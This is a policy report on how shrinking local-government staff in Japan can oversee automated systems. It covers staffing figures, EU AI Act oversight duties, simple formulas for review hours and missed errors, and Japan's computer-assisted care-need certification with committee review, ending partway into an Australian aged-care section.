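# Human oversight of government AI where the staff to do it are disappearing

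## Why the staff are disappearing and what supervising an AI system requires

Human oversight of government AI means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop what an automated system does for a public authority. Governments use such systems to assess how much care an old person needs, flag families in trouble, place children in nurseries, check tax returns and, in the last few years, draft ordinary office text. Government rules mostly assume that an official looks at the output. This is difficult in ageing and shrinking societies, where governments buy the systems partly because they cannot fill posts, and the same shortage leaves fewer people to check them.

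Checking a system's decisions takes staff time, knowledge and authority, which together make up a government's oversight capacity. Time is the easiest to count. Knowledge is harder to count, because an official who has never decided a case by hand may not recognise a wrong decision. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system when they see an error. Some of the systems that governments rely on run on fixed rules or old statistics and are not AI in today's sense, but the officials who check them face much the same problem.

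Japan has two levels of local government. Its 1,741 municipalities (cities, towns, villages and the wards of Tokyo) keep the resident register, collect local taxes and administer public assistance, health insurance and long-term care insurance. The 47 prefectures above them employ the police and most public school teachers. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, or internal affairs ministry, oversees both levels and counts their staff every April. The latest count, published in the ministry's *令和７年地方公共団体定員管理調査結果の概要* (2025), was 2,809,298 local officials. About 711,000 of them work in the general administration of municipalities, which makes most decisions about residents' taxes, benefits and services.

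### Cuts already made, losses still to come

Policy caused most of the decline in staff so far. Local staff numbers peaked at 3.28 million in 1994 and then fell every year until 2016, to 2.74 million. They fell fastest between 2005 and 2010, when a national reform plan led local governments to cut about 230,000 jobs, or 7.5%. They reorganised offices, dropped or merged programmes and contracted work out to private companies. Schools have lost 213,000 jobs since 1994, partly because there are fewer pupils, while the police and fire services have grown. General administration shrank by 19%, though a change of survey categories in 2001 accounts for some of that.

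The decline then stopped, and since 2017 the total has held level or risen slightly. General administration has grown for eleven years in a row, and the ministry attributes the latest growth to child protection, digital work, disaster prevention and public assistance. So the national totals do not yet show staff disappearing. The large loss is still to come, because there will be fewer people available to hire.

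Japan's population fell from a peak of 128.08 million in 2008 to 123.78 million in 2024, according to the ministry's draft report *持続可能な地方行財政のあり方に関する研究会 報告書（素案）*, which cites projections of 104.68 million for 2050 and 87 million for 2070. The age structure of the local workforce adds to the problem, because an unusually large group born in the second baby boom of the early 1970s will retire by around 2040. *AIの利活用を含む自治体DXについて*, a ministry official's presentation on digital local government (Ishikawa, 2026), puts the group that will then be in its early twenties at about a third the size of the retiring generation. Japan had about 2.1 million births in 1973 and 730,000 in 2023.

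That ratio compares birth cohorts, not applicants or hires. A municipality could in principle maintain its staff numbers by recruiting a larger share of a smaller generation, in competition with every other employer. The timing is also approximate, since a child born in 2023 won't turn twenty until 2043. The ministry's 2018 estimate of about half was based on the 950,000 births of 2017. The ministry later noted that births had since fallen faster than officially projected, to about 690,000 in 2024 instead of 760,000.

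Recruitment is already difficult in Japan's large cities as well as its remote villages. Lee (2026), in *"지원자 0명인 곳도 있다"…日 대도시조차 '공무원 부족' 비상*, cites a report in the Japanese business daily Nikkei that the "designated cities", large cities with some of the powers of a prefecture, are struggling to hire. Some openings drew no applicants, and higher pay alone looked unlikely to solve the problem.

Some municipalities are adding staff while others are still cutting. *自治体職員数の物差し「定員モデル」、総務省研究会が改定議論* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reports what four of them told a ministry study group in October 2026 about their staffing. Abiko, a city of 132,000 people in Chiba prefecture, went from 1,080 staff in fiscal 1996 to 851 in fiscal 2018. It has now dropped reduction as a goal and plans for 920 in fiscal 2027, up from 876 in 2023. More than half of the increase is firefighters, mainly for a new station, so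 it adds little to the city's capacity to check software. Ainan, a town of 18,000 in Ehime prefecture where nearly half the residents are elderly, has cut its regular staff from 467 to 416 since fiscal 2013 by replacing only some of those who leave, and it plans to reach 405. Sekigahara, in Gifu prefecture, has about 80 officials. Two-thirds of them are over forty, and many cover several jobs at once, so unexpected tasks are hard to take on.

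Japan's government has been planning for smaller municipal staffs since July 2018, when a ministry study group published *自治体戦略２０４０構想研究会 第二次報告* (2018), a report on what local government should look like in 2040. The group proposed municipalities that could perform their essential functions with half the usual staff. Annual births had fallen to less than half their early-1970s level, so public and private employers would have to share a much smaller pool of workers. The group therefore recommended that municipalities use AI and robotics for every clerical task they can process, put their computer systems on a common standard and share scarce specialists.

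The halving was a design target, and the cohort arithmetic does not make it a forecast of how many officials there will be. Critics attacked the plan mainly as a threat to local self-government. Sakakibara (2019), in *地域活性化と自治体戦略2040構想*, wrote that it seemed to throw away the idea of local autonomy, and noted that the national bar federation had filed a formal opinion on it. For oversight, the weak point is that the study group named planning and direct service to residents as the work people should keep, but did not name checking the machines, which somebody in the halved workforce would also have to do.

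### Few digital staff, many AI systems

Ordinary caseworkers can review a system's outputs, but somebody with technical knowledge has to choose the system, test it and deal with the vendor, the private company that builds or runs it. Ishikawa reproduces the ministry's fiscal 2024 count of the officials in each municipality who handle digital and information work of any kind.

| Population of municipality | None or one | 2 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 11 or more | Municipalities |
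|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 145 | 363 | 20 | 4 | 532 |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 44 | 531 | 102 | 15 | 692 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 0 | 97 | 120 | 20 | 237 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 0 | 29 | 63 | 56 | 148 |
| Over 200,000 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 110 | 132 |
| All | 189 | 1,029 | 318 | 205 | 1,741 |

All 189 municipalities with one such official or none have 50,000 people or fewer, and they make up 15% of municipalities of that size. Nine of them have none. Overall, 70% of municipalities have five or fewer. The 2018 study group found five or fewer information staff in about two-thirds of local governments. The two counts may define the job differently, but there is no sign of growth where staff are fewest. These officials handle AI on top of running the networks, the security rules and the move to standard systems.

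According to Jiji Press' *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026), 74% of local governments were already using AI in some form in October 2025. The figure apparently comes from a survey, also cited by Ishikawa, in which 1,322 of 1,788 prefectures and municipalities had introduced some kind of AI tool. That total includes 48 governments that had only robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed keystrokes. Without them the share is 71%. By then, every prefecture and designated city had adopted generative AI, the kind that writes text, as had 46% of the remaining municipalities, up from 9% at the end of 2023. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps to reach a goal, were still rare outside trials, though a ministry study group considered them in July 2026.

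Much of this use carries little risk. The most common tasks for generative AI were drafting greeting speeches, summarising minutes and preparing answers for the local assembly, and the official who asked for the text reads it anyway. Other systems are more involved in decisions about people. Saitama, a city north of Tokyo, used to spend about 1,500 staff hours matching several thousand children to nursery places. A rule-based program now does it in under an hour. In a trial in a city of about 746,000 people, a tool for tracing tax debtors' assets cut the time officials spent on each judgement from 30 minutes to three. Local governments buy these systems to save staff time, and thorough checking would reduce the savings.

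### The work of oversight

Overseeing an AI system begins before anyone buys it. Officials have to decide what the system is for and what would count as an error, test it on past cases where they know the right answer, and write into the contract what the vendor must disclose and repair. Small governments have almost as much of this work to do as large ones. A town with 500 cases a year needs nearly the same test as a city with 50,000, but has far fewer cases to test on.

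Once the system is running, officials review its outputs. In a full review, they check every output before it takes effect. In a sample review, they check only some, chosen at random or by risk. The people who used to make the decisions do most of the reviewing, and the work grows with the number of cases.

Complaints reveal errors that the office missed, and each complaint needs an official who can reopen the case and explain the result. Complaints work best where the person affected can see the mistake. A foreign resident can tell that a translated notice makes no sense, but parents whose child was refused a nursery place can hardly tell whether the program ranked them correctly, because they cannot see other families' scores.

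An auditor looks back over many cases at once to check whether errors gather in one district or one kind of household, and whether the reviewers ever disagree with the machine's output. This requires stored records and some statistics. Local governments' experience with cybersecurity is not encouraging. Ishikawa lists security audits, risk assessments and security clauses in contracts among the protections they tend to neglect. In a small town, the same one or two people would have to audit the AI.

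Stopping a system takes authority and a way to carry on without it. If Saitama had to switch off its nursery program in the middle of admission season, the city would need roughly the 1,500 hours that matching used to take, and officials who still know how to do it. Such officials become harder to find each year that the program works well.

### What the rules ask for

European Union law specifies what the people overseeing an AI system must be able to do. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly,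 disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the authority that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system in use, suspend it if a serious risk appears, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

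Neither article sets a general share of outputs that overseers must review, or a minimum time for reviewing them. The closest rule to a quota covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a benefits office, the law describes who should oversee the system and what they must be able to do, but leaves how much they check to a judgement about risk.

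These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, described in the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which cover most government uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Organisations that use AI already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

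Japan relies on advice. Its AI law of May 2025 makes local governments responsible for promoting AI in ways that suit their area, and the national guidelines for organisations that use AI are voluntary. The most specific guidance for municipalities is *自治体におけるAIの利用に関するワーキンググループ 報告書* (2025), from a working group of the internal affairs ministry. It recommends that every local government adopt a rule requiring a person to check everything generative AI produces. For translations, searches and summaries that do not touch on life or safety, it would also let municipalities publish the output with a warning that it may contain mistakes, and correct these when residents point them out.

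Taken literally, the Japanese advice calls for nearly full review, which is more checking than the European law requires. But it has no legal force, and it doesn't cover how municipalities should find the staff hours. At the end of 2024, 1,004 municipalities had no guidelines for staff on generative AI, and neither did 97 of the 573 local governments already using it. Under a template the ministry issued in December 2025, officials take a training course before they use the tools, check the output as strictly as its purpose requires, and report any incident to the section in charge of information policy, which has at most one person in 189 municipalities.

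### Counting hours and missed errors

Two short formulas show what a given amount of checking costs and what it achieves.

Hours needed = decisions × share reviewed × time per review

Errors missed = errors × (1 − share reviewed × chance that a reviewer notices)

In a hypothetical office, an AI system makes 20,000 decisions a year, and 2% of them, or 400, are wrong. Each review takes six minutes, and reviewers notice half the errors in the decisions they check. Reviewing every decision takes 2,000 hours, somewhat more than one official's working year, and still misses 200 errors. Reviewing a random 5% takes 100 hours and covers 1,000 decisions. About 20 of those are wrong, and reviewers catch about 10, which leaves about 390 of the year's errors uncorrected.

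The sample also makes the system look more accurate than it is. Reviewers find ten errors in 1,000 decisions, which suggests an error rate of 1%, but the true rate is 2% because they miss half the errors. A larger sample would not fix this, since even a full review of 20,000 decisions would find 200 errors and give the same 1%. To correct the figure, the office has to learn how often its reviewers notice a mistake, for instance by slipping in cases that it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

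The table adds two variations, also with invented figures. In one, reviewers rush through every case in three minutes and notice a quarter of the errors. In the other, the office can pick out the riskiest fifth of its decisions, which contains 60% of the errors.

| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed | Hours | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
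| Hurried full review | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Random sample, 5% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 390 |
| Riskiest 20% | 4,000 | 400 | 120 | 280 |

Reviewing a random sample takes ten hours of work per error found, the same as full review, but covers fewer decisions. Choosing decisions by risk reduces this to a little over three hours per error, provided that the office can tell which decisions are risky. Errors nobody expected will remain among the 16,000 decisions that no one opens, so an office that chooses only by risk needs some random checks as well. Besides correcting the ten mistakes a sample finds, the office can repair the system and search for the same fault elsewhere if those mistakes share a cause.

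Much depends on the chance that a reviewer notices an error, which is the figure offices are least likely to know. If it rose from 50% to 80%, full review would miss 80 errors instead of 200, with no extra hours of work. Automation bias, which psychologists have measured in experiments, lowers it. So does deskilling, in which people lose a skill because a machine does the work and they no longer practise it. The ministry's working group warned that relying heavily on AI for office writing could keep officials from learning to read, write and plan well, and that people who cannot do these things themselves cannot judge what the AI produces. This warning rests on reasoning rather than a finding, but it is directly relevant to a workforce about to lose its most experienced members. A new recruit who has only ever approved a machine's drafts counts as a full reviewer in the hours formula but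 may catch very few errors.

Suppose a small town uses the same invented system for 500 decisions a year. Reviewing all of them would take 50 hours, which even a short-staffed office can probably find. The system makes about ten errors a year, but a 5% sample would cover only 25 decisions, and in nearly four years out of five the reviewers would find no errors. The town would do better to check every decision. The formulas leave out the time needed to choose, test and audit the system and to keep a manual fallback ready. That time stays nearly the same however few decisions there are, and in a small town the work falls to the one official who also looks after the network.

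## Care-need certification in Japan: a computer judges first and a committee checks

Japan's long-term care insurance has an unusually long record of large-scale human review of computer assessments. Since it began in April 2000, a computer has estimated how many minutes of care each applicant needs, and a committee of health and welfare experts has then confirmed or changed the result. A higher care level entitles a person to more services, and level 3 is normally the lowest that qualifies for a special nursing home. About 2.2 million people held a certificate at the end of April 2000. By December 2025 about 7.36 million did, according to Takahashi and colleagues (2026). Their report, *機械学習を用いた介護認定審査会の審査判定プロセス等を補助するシステムを開発するための研究*, describes a government-funded project to build a machine-learning system to assist the committees.

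The current program is a statistical tree model, not AI in today's sense. It cannot read text and does not learn from new cases. Municipalities appoint doctors, dentists, pharmacists, nurses and care workers to the committee panels that check its results. They serve alongside their own jobs, and most are not officials.

### From 74 answers to a number of minutes

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (the health ministry) set out the procedure in *要介護認定の迅速化・正確性確保について* (2024), its slides for a government hearing on speeding up certification. After a person applies, a surveyor visits and fills in 74 items on physical function, daily activities, cognition, behaviour and social life. Each item has a fixed set of answers, and the surveyor adds notes on anything the answers leave out. Meanwhile, the applicant's doctor writes an opinion.

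The software computes summary scores for groups of answers, using the 74 answers and five items from the doctor's opinion. It then runs these through tree diagrams. Each tree sorts people by one answer after another into groups of similar people, and assigns each person the care time typical of their group. The trees estimate minutes for eight kinds of care: meals, moving about, toileting, hygiene, household help, behavioural symptoms of dementia, rehabilitation and medical care. The total number of minutes gives the care level.

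| Estimated minutes | Computer's result |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | Not eligible |
| 25 to under 32 | Support level 1 |
| 32 to under 50 | Support level 2 or care level 1 |
| 50 to under 70 | Care level 2 |
| 70 to under 90 | Care level 3 |
| 90 to under 110 | Care level 4 |
| 110 or more | Care level 5 |

In the ministry's example, the eight estimates add up to 93.2 minutes, within the 90-to-110 range for care level 4. The total is only 3.2 minutes above the lower threshold, so a few different answers from the surveyor could have produced level 3. Level 5 would require another 16.8 minutes.

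A panel then reads the computer's result together with the surveyor's notes and the doctor's opinion, and changes the level if these papers show that the result does not match the person's need. It has more freedom to do so than assessors in Australia, who are limited in when they can overrule their tool. For people in the 32-to-50-minute band, the choice between support level 2 and care level 1 depends on whether their condition is likely to stay stable or improve. The municipality issues the certificate based on the panel's decision.

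According to the health ministry's *要介護認定について* (2025), the program bases its estimates on a fiscal 2006 survey of the care given to about 3,500 residents of care facilities, most of whom needed heavy care. The ministry has not updated the estimates since 2009. It also surveyed people living at home, about 1,100 in fiscal 2001 and 530 in fiscal 2006, but used neither survey. In the first, care times for similar people varied so much with who cared for them and in what surroundings that the ministry could not calculate a usable average. It planned a new survey of home and day care for the winter of 2025–26. Until the program uses new data, committees will have to correct estimates based on care in facilities, often for applicants who live at home.

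### How often committees change the result

The most detailed national figures come from a study for the health ministry by Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting (2017), *要介護認定事務の簡素化・効率化等についての調査分析報告書*. It covers 759,339 renewals filed between January and March 2016, excluding a small group whose minutes the program had raised for dementia. Committees raised the computer's result in 11.7% of these cases and lowered it in 3.1%. The study counted moves between support level 2 and care level 1 as changes, although the official definition does not. It reported an overall change rate of around 10%, which had been falling year after year.

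Local figures differ. Saitama, the city whose nursery program appeared in the previous section, presented its own figures in *要介護認定の迅速化・正確性確保について* (2024) at the same hearing. Takahashi and colleagues give counts for Tsukuba, a city north-east of Tokyo.

| Cases | Period | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, renewals | January–March 2016 | 11.7% | 85.2% | 3.1% |
| Saitama, renewals | Fiscal 2018 | 20.4% | 77.9% | 1.7% |
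| Saitama, renewals | Fiscal 2022 | 18.7% | 80.1% | 1.2% |
| Saitama, new applications | Fiscal 2018 | 11.9% | 85.6% | 2.5% |
| Saitama, new applications | Fiscal 2022 | 13.8% | 84.9% | 1.3% |
| Tsukuba, 1,366 cases | Fiscal 2018 | 14.3% | 85.4% | 0.2% |

Saitama's panels changed about a fifth of renewals, compared with 15% nationally two years earlier, and their rate stayed nearly the same over five years. The comparison is rough because Saitama may count changes differently from the national study, and the Tsukuba figures cover only cases where the researchers could match a surveyor's notes to a result. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a person's level depends partly on which city's panel reads the file.

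Applicants and local assemblies have had little chance to see such differences. In June 2024 the cabinet told the health ministry to publish processing times and change rates every year for each municipality. The ministry's mock-up of the tables, in *要介護認定の認定審査期間について* (2024), had columns for processing times but none for change rates. The ministry does give municipalities a tool for comparing their panels and survey answers with those of other municipalities, and sends specialists to sit in on panels and advise them. This amounts to a modest national audit, which a small town could not run alone.

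The national study also found that committees changed some kinds of cases much more often than others. At care level 4, they raised the level of 48.8% of people who could not swallow and 5.9% of everyone else. Changes were most common close to a threshold. The computer put 16,401 people below 25 minutes, which meant they would have lost their certificates, but committees moved 84% of them back into the insurance.

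The person's previous level mattered most. When the computer's new result was lower than that level, committees raised it in 45.5% of cases, compared with 2.8% otherwise. When the new result was higher, they lowered it in 12.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% otherwise. Four-fifths of all increases and nine-tenths of all reductions moved the result towards the person's previous level.

### What a low change rate can mean

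If committees leave 85% of results unchanged, the program may be right about most people, or the committees may be accepting results they should question. The change rate fits both explanations because it counts disagreements, not errors.

Committees work fast. The minutes of the March 2024 hearing, *第８回 健康・医療・介護ワーキング・グループ 議事録* (2024), record the views of several people who had sat on the committees. Tokita, an expert adviser with more than ten years' experience, described sessions of 30 to 40 cases at one or two minutes each, and thought it impossible to judge a person's condition in that time from papers seen for the first time. Automation bias would be unsurprising in these conditions, since agreeing with the computer takes less time than arguing against it.

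But committees raise half of the level 4 applicants who cannot swallow, so they evidently act on certain warning signs rather than simply deferring to the computer. In Tsukuba, Takahashi and colleagues compared the words in surveyors' notes on cases that committees had raised with those on cases they had left unchanged. The clearest differences were in the notes on behaviour, where words such as "thief", "granddaughter" and "shout" were typical of raised cases. The researchers interpret this to mean that the program underrates the work of caring for somebody with dementia who accuses relatives or shouts at them, and that committees make up for it.

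The panels' tendency to restore a person's old level is harder to interpret. If a surveyor meets a frail person on a good day, the estimate of care minutes will be too low, and a panel that restores the old level corrects the error. But a panel could also restore it out of habit, or to spare the person a cut in services. Tokita thought that medical members in particular tend to set the level too high. Any such leniency would look like active human oversight in the statistics.

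The rate may also have fallen because the program took over some of the committees' corrections. From 2003, committees could use a checklist to raise physically able people with dementia by up to two levels. For the 2009 revision, the ministry searched data from 34,401 trial cases for the patterns of answers that led committees to raise such people. It turned these patterns into a score, and the program now adds minutes automatically when the score passes a cut-off. In early 2016 this happened in 26,513 renewals, about 3% of the total. Committees went on to raise people whom the program had already moved up to care level 2 about as often as others at that level. So the overrides were useful as data, and a change rate can fall because earlier reviewers did their work well.

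Change rates alone cannot establish whether panels keep the computer's result because it is accurate or because they defer to it. A municipality could test this by giving the same file to two panels that do not know of each other, or by inserting files with a known mistake. The rates are also harder to interpret after 2018, when many renewals stopped receiving a real review. If a city counts these renewals as unchanged, its rate drops even though its panels behave as before.

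Committees also depend on what the surveyor wrote. In 2002 the internal affairs ministry examined 87 municipalities and found that 82 had handed some or all surveys to care businesses, which could gain from a higher care-need level. Among the municipalities that outsourced all surveys of facility residents, it found that some facilities had falsified answers to obtain higher levels. Prefectural inspectors, not committees, had discovered this. The ministry recommended that municipal staff carry out every third or fourth survey themselves, in effect a sample review of the surveyors. But 25 municipalities said that even one in several was too much for their staff. Since 2006 municipalities have had to survey new applicants themselves or use a designated public-interest body.

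### Too few doctors for the panels

Saitama shows what full review by experts requires. In fiscal 2023 the city had 63 panels of five, with 315 members in all, including 126 doctors. It has 195.9 doctors per 100,000 residents, the lowest among Japan's 20 designated cities, which average 312.1. When a member leaves, the city takes more than four months to find a replacement.

The city's 63 panels each met 24 times a year and handled 30 ordinary cases per session, a number the city had agreed with the medical association and other professional bodies. Together they could handle 45,360 cases a year. For fiscal 2024 the city expected 48,783, excluding those it could simplify. It would need 11 more panels, or 55 more people, to keep up until fiscal 2026, which it told the hearing was impossible. The city officials who check the survey forms before they go to the panels were also struggling to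 keep up. When the city advertised for surveyors in fiscal 2023, nobody applied.

At two minutes per case, Tokita's upper figure, a five-member panel uses ten minutes of expert time, not counting any reading beforehand. If every panel in Japan worked like this, the roughly 4.2 million ordinary reviews of fiscal 2022 would have taken about 700,000 hours of expert time. The previous section's arithmetic assumes an office can buy reviewers' hours, but in Saitama the limit was the number of doctors willing to sit on panels.

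Municipalities can stretch the supply of experts by using smaller panels. The national standard is five members, but a municipality may use as few as three for renewals, or where it has great difficulty finding people, if it judges that quality will not suffer. This cuts the expert time per case by up to 40%. It also leaves fewer professions on the panel, which makes it less likely that someone will recognise, say, a swallowing problem that the survey understates.

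Committees can meet online without checking cases any less thoroughly. Saitama started with one online panel in fiscal 2020 and had 18 by the end of fiscal 2023, which saved members travelling time. In a ministry survey of about a hundred municipalities in December 2023, half still held every meeting in person, and three-quarters sent the papers by post.

### Simplified review since 2018

In April 2018 the health ministry allowed municipalities to stop examining some renewals individually. A case qualifies only if it meets all six of these conditions:

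1. The person is 65 or older.
2. The application is a renewal.
3. The computer's result matches the level the person already holds.
4. The previous certificate was valid for at least 12 months.
5. If the result is support level 2 or care level 1, the software classes the person's condition as stable.
6. The estimated time is not within three minutes of the next heavier level.

The person in the 93.2-minute example could qualify if the other conditions held, because they are nearly 17 minutes short of level 5. Being only 3.2 minutes above level 3 would not disqualify them. The last condition guards against giving people too little care but not too much, which is consistent with the committees raising results far more often than they lower them.

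A panel still formally decides. In Saitama it receives a list of ten names per session with the computer's results and approves them together. The city told the hearing that this approval was a formality and that nobody examined the individual cases. All six municipalities and joint authorities that the health ministry interviewed in 2023 also approved such cases in batches, and one of them said it did not know how reliable the results were.

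The ministry's figures show how quickly the practice has spread.

| Fiscal year | Renewals | Met the conditions | Simplified | Share of qualifying cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,380,449 | 401,531 | 147,824 | 37% |
| 2021 | 1,868,108 | 612,683 | 280,137 | 46% |
| 2022 | 2,178,463 | 726,572 | 379,456 | 52% |

Simplified cases made up about 8% of all applications in fiscal 2022. Municipalities left nearly half of the qualifying cases to ordinary review, although they were short of reviewers. Some municipalities add their own conditions, and some found that preparing the lists took as much work as it saved.

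The evidence for the policy predates it. Mitsubishi UFJ's study simulated a similar rule on the 2016 renewals, keeping full review for everyone whose level had changed, who could not swallow or who was within five minutes of a heavier level. Committees would then have examined 404,696 renewals instead of 759,339. In the group they would have skipped, they had raised only 1.3% of results and lowered 0.4%. Committees would therefore have reviewed about half of the renewals and still made about 95% of their increases.

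Saitama cites national data for fiscal 2016 in which the computer's result matched the committee's decision in 97.1% of the cases that met the six conditions. If the 2.9% mismatch rate still held in fiscal 2022, about 11,000 of the people with simplified renewals kept a care-need level that an ordinary panel would have changed.

That estimate assumes that the 2016 panels reviewed cases properly. They had a minute or two per case, and little reason to look closely when the computer's result matched the old level. High agreement in these cases could mean that the program is accurate, or that reviewers pay least attention when nothing seems to have changed. Nobody appears to have tested this since. Uda and colleagues (2026), in *要介護認定等の簡素化に関連する対象者側要因に関する文献検討*, searched for studies of simplified review published between 2015 and March 2026. Only two documents met their criteria, both from before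 2018, and neither used data from after simplified review was introduced. A municipality could begin testing this by sending a small random share of its qualifying cases to an ordinary panel, without telling the members, and counting how many results the panel changes.

The process was simplified further during the pandemic. Where a home visit was difficult, municipalities could extend a certificate by up to 12 months without a survey, computer result or panel. Saitama did this for 25% of those due for renewal in fiscal 2020 and 45% in fiscal 2022. It reported no complaints from people unable to get services because their level was out of date, and proposed permanently allowing such extensions for people in a stable condition if a care manager or similar professional agrees. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because people whose condition had worsened could apply for a new level at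 any time and those who had improved had no reason to complain.

### Speed against scrutiny

The law gives municipalities 30 days to decide. In fiscal 2024 they took 39.9 days on average and met the limit in 22.8% of cases. Small municipalities were no slower than large ones in the health ministry's data for late 2022 and early 2023, although individual municipalities averaged anywhere from 20 to 79 days.

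Delays do the most harm to people with terminal cancer, who often decline from independence to complete dependence within about two months. Naomi Sakurai of the Japan Federation of Cancer Patient Groups told the hearing about a friend who applied a month before dying and received a certificate only three days before death. It was for one of the two support levels, which are meant for people who need only light help. Sakurai also cited a National Cancer Center survey of bereaved families, which found that 23% of patients who had not used care insurance had applied for it but could not use it. The health ministry pointed out that a certificate takes effect from the date of application and that services can begin on a provisional plan. A doctor at the hearing replied that if the final level is lower than expected, the insurance doesn't cover all the services already used.

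There is disagreement about how much of the delay the committees cause. In its reform plan, the cabinet attributes more than half of the delay to them and puts the time between the computer's result and the committee's decision at 22.4 days in late fiscal 2022. Kentaro Higashi, who chairs the national association of geriatric health facilities, argued that the real bottleneck is the home survey, which municipalities cannot find people to conduct, and that automating the committee would save little time. Of 108 municipalities that answered a ministry survey, 93% complained that doctors' opinions were slow to arrive and 24% that there were too few committee meetings.

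Saitama's record suggests that simplification helps. The wait between the computer's result and the panel fell from 25 days in fiscal 2017 to 15 in fiscal 2018, when simplified review began. Applications also fell by a tenth that year, but in fiscal 2019 they rose above their 2017 level and the wait still shortened to 13 days. The city has added three panels since 2017, but that increase is too small to explain most of the gain. The whole process still took 43 days in fiscal 2023, so the other stages matter at least as much.

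Saitama wants to go further and certify simplified cases without showing them to a panel. An advisory council to the health ministry objected in December 2022 that without a joint review by impartial experts, it would be hard to keep certification fair and medically sound. At the hearing, a ministry official added that having outsiders present is itself a restraint, because otherwise nobody would check the work of the surveyor and the software before a certificate was issued. When challenged, the official conceded that a few minutes per case might not be much of a restraint.

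Yoshihiro Takayama, a hospital doctor and committee member in Okinawa, proposed treating the computer's result as a provisional decision. It would become final unless the care manager objected, and panels would spend their time on disputed cases. Takayama thought panels almost never detect inflated surveys and that municipalities should look for these with unannounced checks. The proposal would use scarce doctors on cases where somebody already sees a problem, but almost all objections would come from people whose level was too low. Results that were too high would go through and raise the cost of the insurance unless municipalities made the checks. In 2002, many lacked the staff to do so.

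The case for simplifying review is strong for stable renewals, because reviewing them in full takes doctors away from applicants whose files the panels change ten times as often, and makes everyone wait longer. The case is weaker for new applicants, who have no settled care level for the panel to compare with, and for people who report a change in their condition, whose existing level no longer fits. In Mitsubishi UFJ's survey of 3,483 committee members, 77% thought change-of-condition applications needed ordinary review even if the person seemed stable, and 81% said the same where carers had to cope with behavioural symptoms of dementia.

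Terminal cancer is an exception for a different reason. The patient's decline is predictable, and the doctor who can best predict it is already treating them. Sakurai and several doctors therefore asked for immediate certification on a doctor's word, at care level 5 for patients with about a month to live. This would replace the committee's judgement with that of one well-informed professional, which a committee meeting weeks later could hardly improve on.

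### Machine learning for the committee

Under the cabinet's plan of 21 June 2024, the health ministry must decide by March 2027, the end of fiscal 2026, how to widen simplified review, for example to some change-of-condition applications from people with cancer. It must also run a model project in which committees use machine learning. Both measures are due to take effect in fiscal 2027. The ministry is also to consider, on the same timetable, adding data on home care to the current program and revising the survey items for people with dementia.

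Takahashi's three-year project, which began in fiscal 2025, is meant to assist committees without replacing them. For each case, the system would show how likely the committee is to change the computer's result, flag points that need attention and set out the reasons. The members would then decide. The researchers plan to combine fixed rules with a large language model, which can read the surveyor's notes and the doctor's opinion. The existing program does not use the notes or most of the opinion, although committees find many of their grounds for changing a result in these documents.

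The team spent the first year mostly on preparation. Using national records of renewals from fiscal 2021, it looked for survey answers that identify people whose result a committee will not change. It aimed for at least 95% of the people selected to be unchanged cases, and for the selection to contain fewer than 5% of all the cases that committees changed. Single answers often identified too few people to be useful, so the team intends to combine answers on movement, daily activities and cognition. It also asked committee members what makes them raise a level, and 384 replied.

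The team tested five AI models on a made-up, two-page doctor's opinion. Three commercial models transcribed the handwriting with 91% to 94% accuracy, while two that a municipality could run on its own machines reached 78% and 40%. The test used only one document, and models improve quickly. But the researchers hold that municipalities cannot send such sensitive health records to an outside commercial service, so the system has to run on local machines or in a closed government cloud. Only about 3.7% of local governments had finished moving their 20 main administrative systems to standard versions on the government cloud. For now, many towns would need their own machines and someone to maintain them.

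The project's literature review also warns that members may rely on the system too much, and that checking its output could take as much work as the review it was supposed to ease. Training the system on past committee decisions adds another risk, because it learns to predict what committees did, whether or not they were right. If committees overlooked a certain kind of need, the system will give those cases a low chance of change, and members with two minutes per file will probably pass over them again. The team hopes to find such biases by asking committee members to evaluate the system and studying where they disagree with it. This will work best if members write down their own judgement before they see the prediction, which adds time to each case in the evaluation.

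## Aged-care assessment in Australia: limits on overruling the algorithm

Australia, like Japan, uses a computer program to turn answers about an older person's condition into an entitlement to care. Japanese committees can change their program's result, but since 1 November 2025 Australian assessors have had to accept the result that sets a person's level of ongoing support at home. The Australian program is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, and some of the people who helped design it have criticised it. Australia's population is ageing but still growing, so this case shows the effects of a design choice, not of depopulation. Governments running short of skilled staff may still be drawn to the same design.

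### From the interview to a funding level

In February 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended that Australia replace its two assessment programs with a single process. The health department adopted an assessment tool for the single process that it had begun developing in 2020. Outside organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

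An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and records answers about health, abilities and living circumstances. The tool includes 11 established clinical tests and questionnaires, and the assessor uses the ones relevant to the case. Assessing a person with complex needs can take up to three hours, according to *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's account of a 2026 Senate hearing. Assessors did about 24% of assessments by telephone, so they could not watch those applicants stand up or cross a room.

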